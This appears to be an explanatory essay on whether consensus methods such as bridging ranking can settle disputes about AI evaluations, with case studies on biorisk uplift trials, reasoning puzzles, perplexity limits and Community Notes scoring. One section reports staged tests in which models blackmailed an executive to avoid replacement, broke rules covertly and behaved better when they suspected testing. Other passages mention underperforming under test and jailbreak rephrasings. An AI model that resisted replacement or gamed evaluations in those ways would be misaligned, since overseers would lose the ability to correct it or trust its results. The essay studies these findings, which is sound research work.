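# Can cross-partisan consensus mechanisms settle disputed claims about AI risk?

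## What is disputed about AI evaluations, and the methods proposed to settle it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, and people use the result as evidence about risk. AI companies run evaluations on their own models, and government institutes and independent research groups also run them. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with automatic marking. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) separates tests of capability from tests of propensity, because a model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. Evaluations cover a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's report on its GPT-6.2 Astra model, excerpted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), includes one test in which the model estimates how likely an unpublished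 experiment is to support a hypothesis, and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about what an evaluation result shows. One reader may take a high score in biology as evidence that a model could teach a terrorist, while another may think the model is only repeating what anyone could look up. Three methods developed outside AI might help with these disputes: bridging ranking, adversarial collaboration, and expert elicitation combined with forecasting. All three are cross-partisan in a broad sense, because they are meant to produce findings that people who usually disagree can accept, whether or not those people belong to different political parties.

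### One claim in four steps

One example is the claim that a particular model gives novices real help towards making a pathogen. Evaluators call this uplift, meaning the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task when an AI system helps. No one can responsibly ask untrained people to build a dangerous virus and count how many succeed, so the argument for the claim has to be indirect. The argument is that the model's score on a test indicates a skill, the skill changes what people can do in the world, and that change calls for some action, such as restricting the model.

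*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) takes a similar chain of inferences from Michael Kane, a measurement theorist who wrote about educational and psychological tests. It compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to lose the conclusion. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading AI agents, uses Kane's names for the inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Two people can agree on scoring and generalisation but disagree on extrapolation.

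The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model got 43.8% right, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, lists several ways such scores can mislead. Answers may have leaked into the training data, which raises the score. Poor prompts or missing tools lower it, and a model may underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

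Some published results are hard to interpret. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviews the biology tests of eight AI companies. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its thresholds of concern as multiples of that score. A fivefold threshold would be 125%, and Ho and Berg could not tell from Anthropic's report whether scores could go that high.

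Another dispute is whether a test measures the skill its makers mean it to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. Ho and Berg think the virology test does better here than its rivals because it targets practical know-how. They are less impressed by a part of another benchmark, LAB-Bench, in which the model has to find errors planted in published protocols, because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. They also point out that a model that does badly on these tests probably poses little added danger, whereas a model that does well may or may not. On tests of propensity, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answer about a short hypothetical scenario is poor evidence of how an agent built on that model will act once it has tools and a stream of real messages to deal with.

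The third step, from skill to effect, has drawn the liveliest debate. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading chatbots of the time, with safety filters off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with chatbots finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Too few people finished to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the data across tasks, they estimated that chatbots multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

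Results for biology done at a computer are quite different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, since some studies use written questions and others use laboratory work.

One possible explanation for the laboratory trial's result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through laboratory work and that is hard to convey in text. If so, a better chatbot might not change much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. For the DNA-assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing the right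 fragments because they had included them in their requests. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what people put together in their last attempt. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 people succeeded at the task, so the success rate at the bench among people with a workable plan may have been as high as 41%.

They attribute part of the low uplift to bad advice that 2026 models no longer give, but acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have fared with a correct plan. This dispute about real-world effects depended on what the scoring counted as a correct choice of fragments. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) disputes the reassuring reading on different grounds, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

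A clear effect in the laboratory would not by itself show how much AI raises the risk of an outbreak. Virologists point out that the work needs well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's help to experts matters more and will come sooner.

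People who agree on what the tests show can still disagree about what to do. In 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg found that existing tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but they still judged the company largely justified. Someone who puts the burden of proof on those who predict harm could reach the opposite conclusion from the same tests. SecureBio puts the burden on those who say a model is safe, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one. People can also disagree about which action to take. In the discussion beneath *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, one reply concerns a test on which people often succeed both with and without AI.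 That result would be bad news, but adding safeguards to the model would probably do little about it.

### Kinds of disagreement

These four steps depend on different kinds of belief. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast, and sorted the premises by type. A definitional premise fixes what a word covers, a factual one states what is or was the case, a causal one states that one thing causes another, and an evaluative or moral one judges something good or bad. Koçak and colleagues list forecasts separately but treat them as factual premises in the future tense.

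Two of their examples show why the type of disagreement matters. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks fears of catastrophe are overblown, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether its failures will be recoverable. Andrew Huberman and Eugenia Kuyda disagree about AI companions. Huberman does not contest the reductions in loneliness that Kuyda reports, but he disputes whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good she claims it is, so more data on loneliness would not change his mind.

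Koçak and colleagues also separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root disagreement were resolved. A root disagreement is similar to what forecasters call a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger disputed question. In the debate about existential risk, most root disagreements are about causal premises and forecasts. This finding comes from podcast guests discussing AI in general, so applying it to disputes over particular test results is an inference, though the types of disagreement fit the four steps of the pathogen claim reasonably well.

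| Step | What people dispute | Main type of premise | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Did the model get this result under fair conditions? | Factual | Rerunning the test, opening the records |
| Skill | Does answering such questions amount to knowing how to do the work? | Definitional, partly factual | Fixing the terms before the test |
| Effect | Does the skill make a novice likelier to succeed, with this model or the next? | Causal, forecast | Trials, and time |
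| Decision | How much risk justifies which restriction? | Moral, partly causal | Negotiation, or a rule for deciding |

Disputes about AI evaluations don't always fit a single category. The terms "novice" and "real help" need definitions at every step, and a decision about safeguards depends partly on the causal question of whether they work. Evaluators can avoid some disputes over definitions by specifying what they are evaluating for before they develop the test, as UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, wants them to do. Koçak and colleagues expect data and critical tests to narrow factual and causal disputes, but think disputes over values call for reframing or negotiation.

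### The camps

Four groups often take part in these arguments. People concerned about catastrophe, whom their critics call "doomers", think that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control, and they see a worrying test result as a reason to act early. Sceptics of catastrophe doubt the causal story or want better evidence for it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes a typical demand for precise threat models, and for tests with clear controls instead of assessments that lack rigour. Researchers on present harms study problems such as misinformation and lost jobs, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a diversion. Developers know most about their own models but also have a stake in the results, since, as Ho and Berg note, a worrying result can bring extra safety requirements.

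The groups overlap. For example, Anthropic is a developer but has also paid for studies of how far the need for laboratory skills limits the danger. The groups also don't divide cleanly into supporters and opponents of a claim. A sceptic may resist the pathogen claim because it seems false, while a researcher on present harms may resist it because, true or false, it takes attention from people whom AI is already harming.

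These camps formed around what AI will do and which of its harms deserve attention, whereas a political party is a coalition across many issues, from taxes to foreign policy. Two people who vote the same way can disagree about a virology benchmark. This separation may not last. Koçak and colleagues see a risk that disagreements now based on forecasts and causal models will become conflicts of identity. How closely the camps already follow party lines, or any single divide, is an empirical question that matters a great deal for bridging ranking.

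### What it means to settle a dispute

"Settle" has at least three meanings, and a method can deliver one without the others.

The parties may come to agree and still be wrong. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed its respondents the result of the Active Site trial and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. But that result had surprised most experts in the field and most superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), according to one of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A panel that had settled the question by consensus before the trial could easily have agreed on the wrong answer.

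A correct answer may not settle a dispute. Even if the trial measured its main outcome perfectly, so that four finishers against five is the right answer to the question Active Site posed, people still disagree about what the result means. Rodriguez and colleagues describe some people who took it to confirm the importance of tacit knowledge, and others who took it to show only that the models of mid-2025 were too weak.

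Finally, the losing side may accept a decision that it still disagrees with and that may be wrong. A company that loses a lawsuit pays the damages even if its lawyers still think the judge got the law wrong. Similarly, a developer could hold back a model because a panel it had agreed to obey ruled against release, although its own scientists were unconvinced.

Whether correctness or acceptance matters more depends on the step. For a score or the size of an effect, correctness matters more, and agreement is useful mainly as a sign of it. No measurement could confirm a choice about how much risk to run, so acceptance may be the most that any procedure can offer.

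### Three methods

Bridging ranking is a scoring rule that favours statements approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is in Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteers write and rate short notes on posts, and the system publishes a note only if it scores highly enough under the rule. Applied to the pathogen claim, bridging ranking would pick out statements about a test result that raters from opposed camps found helpful.

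In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly design a test or a set of questions and agree in advance what the answers would mean. For example, people who think tacit knowledge matters and their critics might plan the next laboratory trial together and write down which results would count against each side. Much of the work is finding cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a participant's mind.

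Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting experts' estimates of probabilities or quantities, and their uncertainty about them. In the Delphi method, a common form, experts answer in rounds and see anonymous feedback on the group's answers between rounds. Forecast aggregation combines many people's probabilities into one figure. If the question is later resolved, meaning that its outcome is decided by rules fixed in advance, anyone can check how good the figure was.

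## What a test result can establish, and how past disputes over results ended

A method for reaching agreement cannot add to the evidence a test provides. Some reassuring results provide very little evidence, and probability theory gives a way to calculate how much.

### Likelihood ratios and clean tests

A result is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable when the first is true. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Suppose a person gives even odds that a model is risky, and a test result is half as probable from a risky model as from an acceptable one. The ratio is 0.5, the odds of risk fall to one to two, and the person should now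 put the probability that the model is risky at about 33%.

In safety testing, a typical reassuring result is a clean sheet: evaluators send a model a set of harmful requests, and it gives no harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a clean sheet is worth. Let p1 be the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer from a risky model, and p0 the smaller share that do so from an acceptable one. One harmless answer then has probability 1 − p1 from the risky model and 1 − p0 from the acceptable one. If the n prompts are independent, the probability of n harmless answers in a row is the single-answer probability raised to the power n. Dividing one by the other gives

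likelihood ratio = [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful prompts. If a risky model had a harm rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one had a rate of 0.05%, the risky model would pass all 520 prompts about 59% of the time and the acceptable one about 77% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.77, so someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a model was the risky one should lower that only to about 44% after it passed every prompt.

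The same test is quite informative when the rates are 1% and 0.5%. About 138 prompts without a harmful answer halve the odds that the model is risky, and all 520 cut them by a factor of almost 14. A risky model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so zero is surprising, but with a 0.1% rate it should produce an average of about half a harmful answer, so zero is the most likely result.

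Kaur gives the number of clean prompts needed at various rates, always comparing a risky model with one that does harm half as often.

| Harm rate of the risky model | Prompts needed to halve the odds | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If nobody can run more than 100,000, then even a test that finds no harmful responses cannot halve the odds in the bottom row. The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions. Help with weapons of mass destruction might be as rare as the bottom row assumes, but Kaur does not claim that it is, because nobody has measured the rates well.

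A test that finds no harmful answers can put an upper limit on their rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but test authors often write many variants of one template. If prompts come in families of 25 and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 150 independent ones.

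How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. That regulator needs the odds of danger to fall a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% harm rate and 92,097 at 0.01%. A second regulator who worries more about delay could accept the same numbers and release the model much sooner.

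### What pooling opinions can add

Suppose ten experts read the same test result, which shows no failures on 520 prompts, and each correctly judges that it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.77. The group's combined factor should also be 0.77, because all ten experts are judging the same run. Multiplying their ten factors together would count that run ten times and give about 0.07, making the evidence that the model is safe seem much stronger than it is.

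Under the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, processing data cannot make it more informative about its source. Kaur uses this to argue that rescoring or aggregating test results cannot add to the evidence the test provided. The same reasoning applies to votes, ratings and averaged probabilities if the people giving them know nothing relevant beyond the result, so even a unanimous panel would be no better informed than one careful reader.

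If each of the ten experts had run a separate set of 520 prompts, multiplying would have been correct, because the group would have had evidence from 5,200 prompts. Experts seldom have identical information. One may have watched the same model fail in another language, and another may know that the prompts leaked into its training data. Pooling can also cancel out misreadings, since some people will overestimate what a test with no failures shows and others will underestimate it. That brings the group's estimate closer to 0.77 but cannot move it past that figure.

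The three methods therefore differ in how they can add new information. An adversarial collaboration can produce a new test. Expert elicitation can draw on what each expert privately knows. Bridging ranking selects among statements people have already written, so it adds evidence only when a writer includes a fact that other readers didn't know.

### When a test discriminates

The formula also works for skilled attackers who adapt as they go, if the harm rates are replaced with the attackers' chance of success against each kind of model. Kaur's example is a team that would get harmful output from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign by this team fails, the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 0.11. A fixed list of prompts at the 0.1% harm rate would need about 4,400 clean answers to reach the same ratio.

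If a team breaks 90% of risky models and also 90% of acceptable ones, neither its successes nor its failures are evidence of whether a model is risky. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence when nobody has tried the same attack on a model known to be acceptable. Evaluators also need to test a model known to be dangerous, to check that their procedure would catch it. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them. When evaluators count trials, a hundred messages from one expert count as a single trial if each message was shaped by the last reply.

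A large and discriminating test can still fail if it does not resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the users' messages. But ordinary messages are not attacks, so this comparison does not show how well the suites represent people who mean harm. Without some reason to think that the test resembles use, a test with no failures does not establish an upper limit on harm in use.

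Passing must also reflect a lasting property of the model. A model may refuse a request in the present tense but comply when someone puts it in the past tense, translates it, encodes it or sets it in a role-play. In that case, the test found a reaction to particular wording. A model that detects tests and behaves better during them also fails this condition, and more prompts of the same kind would not reveal it.

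### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many readers took as proof that AI models do not really reason. The group tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps at length before they answer, on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding one piece at a time. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

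The models handled small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point they also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection was that Apple had marked models down for failing to solve impossible versions of the River Crossing puzzle. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Apple's larger puzzles used a boat for three people, which cannot get six or more pairs across under these rules.

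Lawsen argued that models failed the Hanoi puzzle because a full list of moves becomes very long and they cut it short. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, they were highly accurate, although there were too few trials for a firm statistical conclusion. But by Lawsen's own arithmetic, at about ten tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per move, the output limit left room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen suggested that the models were choosing to stop early.

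In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. This is strong evidence against Lawsen's account, because a model that was only cutting a long answer short should get the moves right until it stops.

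Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and reached a different conclusion about each. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the Hanoi puzzle a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long, and it still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

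It was still unclear what the Hanoi failures meant. According to a calculation in Lawsen's reply, a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right will complete an error-free answer of 10,000 tokens less than 37% of the time. Lawsen was criticising the argument built on this calculation, but it still implies that a model that understands the method and occasionally slips will also collapse on long puzzles. If collapse is about equally probable whether a model cannot reason or merely slips, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and observing the collapse again does not help distinguish the two explanations.

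To tell these explanations apart, we need a test for which they predict different results. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that the fall in accuracy on longer tasks fit the curve that small random errors would produce well. Its version of the Hanoi puzzle labelled the disks in random order, so models could not recite a memorised solution. Shojaee and colleagues had reported that one model still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, but a model can make small errors even without that randomness.

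*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the puzzle into single moves and chooses each move by a vote among several calls to a language model. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. This makes it hard to maintain that language models cannot be part of a reliable long procedure. A critic can still credit the voting and the splitting for the success, and the paper sets aside whether the models are really thinking as a philosophical question.

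Opinion changed most about the impossible puzzles, where the original scores were indefensible. An independent test reproduced the failure on long Hanoi puzzles. People still don't agree on what "genuine reasoning" means. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as unclear whether high scores come from reasoning, familiar training data or longer working, much as Shojaee and colleagues did in 2025.

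### Trials of help with biology

Early tests of the claim that chatbots help novices develop biological weapons assessed written plans and answers. In January 2024 the research institute RAND reported on teams that played attackers and wrote plans, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same month OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, in which a randomly chosen half had GPT-4 as well as the internet. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

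By May 2025 the results of written tests looked more worrying. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, while those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The standard objection to all of these trials was that writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and more written tests could not answer that objection. The two sides expected different results in a laboratory, which made the Active Site trial worth its considerable cost.

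In that trial, four of 77 participants with chatbots finished, compared with five of 76 without. How much this apparent null result shows depends on which hypotheses it is supposed to separate. A rough calculation gives the probability that, of nine finishers in total, only four would come from the chatbot group. If chatbots multiplied a novice's chance of finishing by five, this split would be more than thirty times less probable than if they made no difference. If they doubled the chance, it would be only about two and a half times less probable. If they raised the chance by 40%, which is close to the researchers' own pooled estimate across tasks, the split would be almost as probable as if they had no effect.

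The trial gave people who feared a dramatic effect from the chatbots of mid-2025 a good reason to change their minds, but it gave much less reason to anyone who expected a modest effect. Someone who cites it as showing that chatbots do not help can be right that the effect was not dramatic, and someone who dismisses it as too small can be right that it does not settle whether there was a modest one.

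The result changed opinions partly because it surprised many forecasters. The later argument about tacit knowledge did not require a new trial. In their recount, Rodriguez and colleagues judged novices by what they put together instead of what they requested, which changed what counted as knowing what to do.

The remaining uncertainty is partly due to the trial's size, and a larger trial could separate a modest effect from none. The trial also tested chatbots from mid-2025, so its findings are weak evidence of how much their successors can help a novice. By the time a careful laboratory study is finished, developers may have replaced the models it tested. Any repeat would still leave some uncertainty, because the trials use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work, and people must judge from other evidence how good the stand-ins are.

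### Tests that reported deception

In 2025 several groups reported that AI models would deceive or threaten people in staged situations. The best-known case came from a study of 16 models from several companies, which Anthropic published in June. In one scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Some readers took this as evidence that models had acquired their own aim of avoiding shutdown.

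The following month a group led by Christopher Summerfield, mostly at UK AISI, published *Lessons from a Chimp*, a criticism of such research. *Lessons from a Chimp* compared work on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers had recorded impressive sequences of signs from a chimpanzee called Nim, but Herbert Terrace, who led the project, later went through the videotapes and concluded that Nim was largely responding to cues from the trainers. The paper argued that work on scheming likewise relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and a clear theory, and described behaviour in words that assume a mind with intentions. It did not argue that scheming is impossible.

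Much of this criticism is about discrimination in Kaur's sense. A 96% rate of blackmail would be little evidence of a hidden aim if a model with no lasting aims, one that simply follows the story's cues, would also write the blackmail message in nearly every run. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses would then be close to 1. To tell them apart, a researcher needs conditions in which they predict different behaviour.

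Anthropic's study included some such conditions. In a related scenario about leaking company secrets, the researchers removed both the threat to the model and the conflict between its goals and the company's, and no model leaked anything. This counts against the idea that the models misbehave at random, but it doesn't show whether they were pursuing an aim or continuing a story, because the same changes removed what made the story point towards a leak. In another variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This difference counts against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious fiction, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not reliably reflect them.

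In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a new training method had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. They also found that the trained model more often mentioned that it was being tested, and that this awareness itself reduced the rule-breaking. The experiment showed that training can change the behaviour, but not how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

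The two sides largely agreed on what the models had written in the tests, but disagreed about what to call it and what it predicted. The name makes little difference for some decisions. A company that lets an AI agent send email has reason to block blackmail whether the model is pursuing an aim or acting out a story. But the distinction matters a great deal for forecasting how a more capable model will behave in an unfamiliar setting, and no experiment has settled that part of the disagreement.

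### Perplexity as a yardstick

The most recent of the four disputes concerns a measurement that both sides accept as a useful research tool. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. To calculate its logarithm, called the log-perplexity or loss, a developer takes text the model has not seen, finds the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower figure means better prediction.

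Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specified milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader case for limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted safeguards in place before each step up in AI ability.

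OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models to support the idea, measured on text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Log-perplexity appeals to people worried about the pace of AI because it tracks general progress in one number, and developers can measure it without waiting for somebody to design a test of each new ability.

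An early objection was that the number may not be comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, with a total loss of 30, but one splits it into 40 tokens and the other into 60. Their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.5, so the second model looks better and would reach a shared limit sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but companies would still need to agree on which text to use.

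On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan's main objection was that loss describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan supported this with Anthropic's in-house scores of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

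Kaplan also argued that a developer could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker, and so comply with a limit while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) separately illustrate the problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They say a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that such a model would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other proposals for slowing development.

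Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit covering only the first stage of training would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend. The paired scores for OpenAI's models are not evidence for or against this forecast about companies.

The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's essay had already listed problems with the idea, including progress outside the first stage of training and the difficulty of comparing companies. Pachocki had also asked for other measurements alongside perplexity, and Kaplan suggested measuring a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far it speeds up AI research. Neither company has said what evidence would make it give up its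 position on how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan replied less than two weeks after the exchange began, so the lack of a resolution is only weak evidence about whether one is possible.

### What ended the disputes

Each dispute was really several, and they ended in different ways.

| Point in dispute | What ended it |
|---|---|
| Could models solve the larger River Crossing puzzles? | A proof that Apple's largest ones were impossible, then a rerun on solvable ones |
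| Did long answers cause the Hanoi failures? | A rerun in short steps, which still failed |
| Did the chatbots of mid-2025 give novices a very large advantage in the laboratory? | A new experiment |
| Did the novices in that trial know what to do? | A changed definition of a correct choice, at least for some readers |
| Is a model that fails long puzzles reasoning? | Nothing |
| Does blackmail in a staged scenario reveal an aim? | Nothing |
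| Should perplexity set a limit on development? | Nothing so far |

Reruns were quick and cheap. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues needed only access to a commercial model and ten attempts at each puzzle, so anyone who doubted their result could repeat the test. A rerun works when the dispute is over whether a test was fair, because both sides already agree on what a fair test would measure. The new experiment in biology was much slower and more expensive, and it settled only whether there was an effect large enough for it to detect.

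The recount under a changed definition was less conclusive. Rodriguez and colleagues used the same records, and a reader can prefer the original count without making a factual mistake. If the parties had agreed on the definition before seeing the data, neither could have suspected the other of choosing it for the answer it gave.

In disputes that were never resolved, people usually had plenty of data but no result that both sides had agreed in advance would count against one of them. Researchers could find more puzzles that models fail, or more scenarios in which models threaten people, but as long as each side can explain every example, the likelihood ratio stays near 1.

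## How bridging ranking chooses statements

Bridging ranking works from a record of who approved which statements, so nobody has to specify the camps or their members. Twitter (now X) launched Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch, which at first recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. Under such a rule, a camp that supplies nine in ten raters can get its notes recommended without support from any other camp. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that replaced this rule.

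### The model

Volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the system records these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. The model then tries to predict every rating from a few numbers. For rater u and note n,

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters approve of notes in general. The rater's leniency, i_u, is high for someone who calls almost everything helpful. The note intercept, i_n, is the part of a note's approval that the other terms don't explain. The last term multiplies two viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note. It raises the predicted rating if the factors have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ.

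All of these numbers start unknown. A computer adjusts them in small steps until the predictions fit the ratings as well as possible, subject to some penalties. The viewpoint line is therefore the single line that best accounts for past disagreement among raters. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared it with separate measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it captured each country's main political divide. X still gives each rater only one viewpoint number, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026).

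Online shops use similar models to recommend products, but they use the whole sum because they want to predict what a particular customer will like. Community Notes decides by the note intercept. In the version Wojcik and colleagues describe, a note appears publicly if its intercept is at least 0.40, is labeled "not helpful" if it is −0.08 or below, and needs more ratings if it is in between. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same thresholds with X's published code. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that the note's viewpoint factor must also be smaller than 0.5 in absolute value, which keeps out notes with a strong lean.

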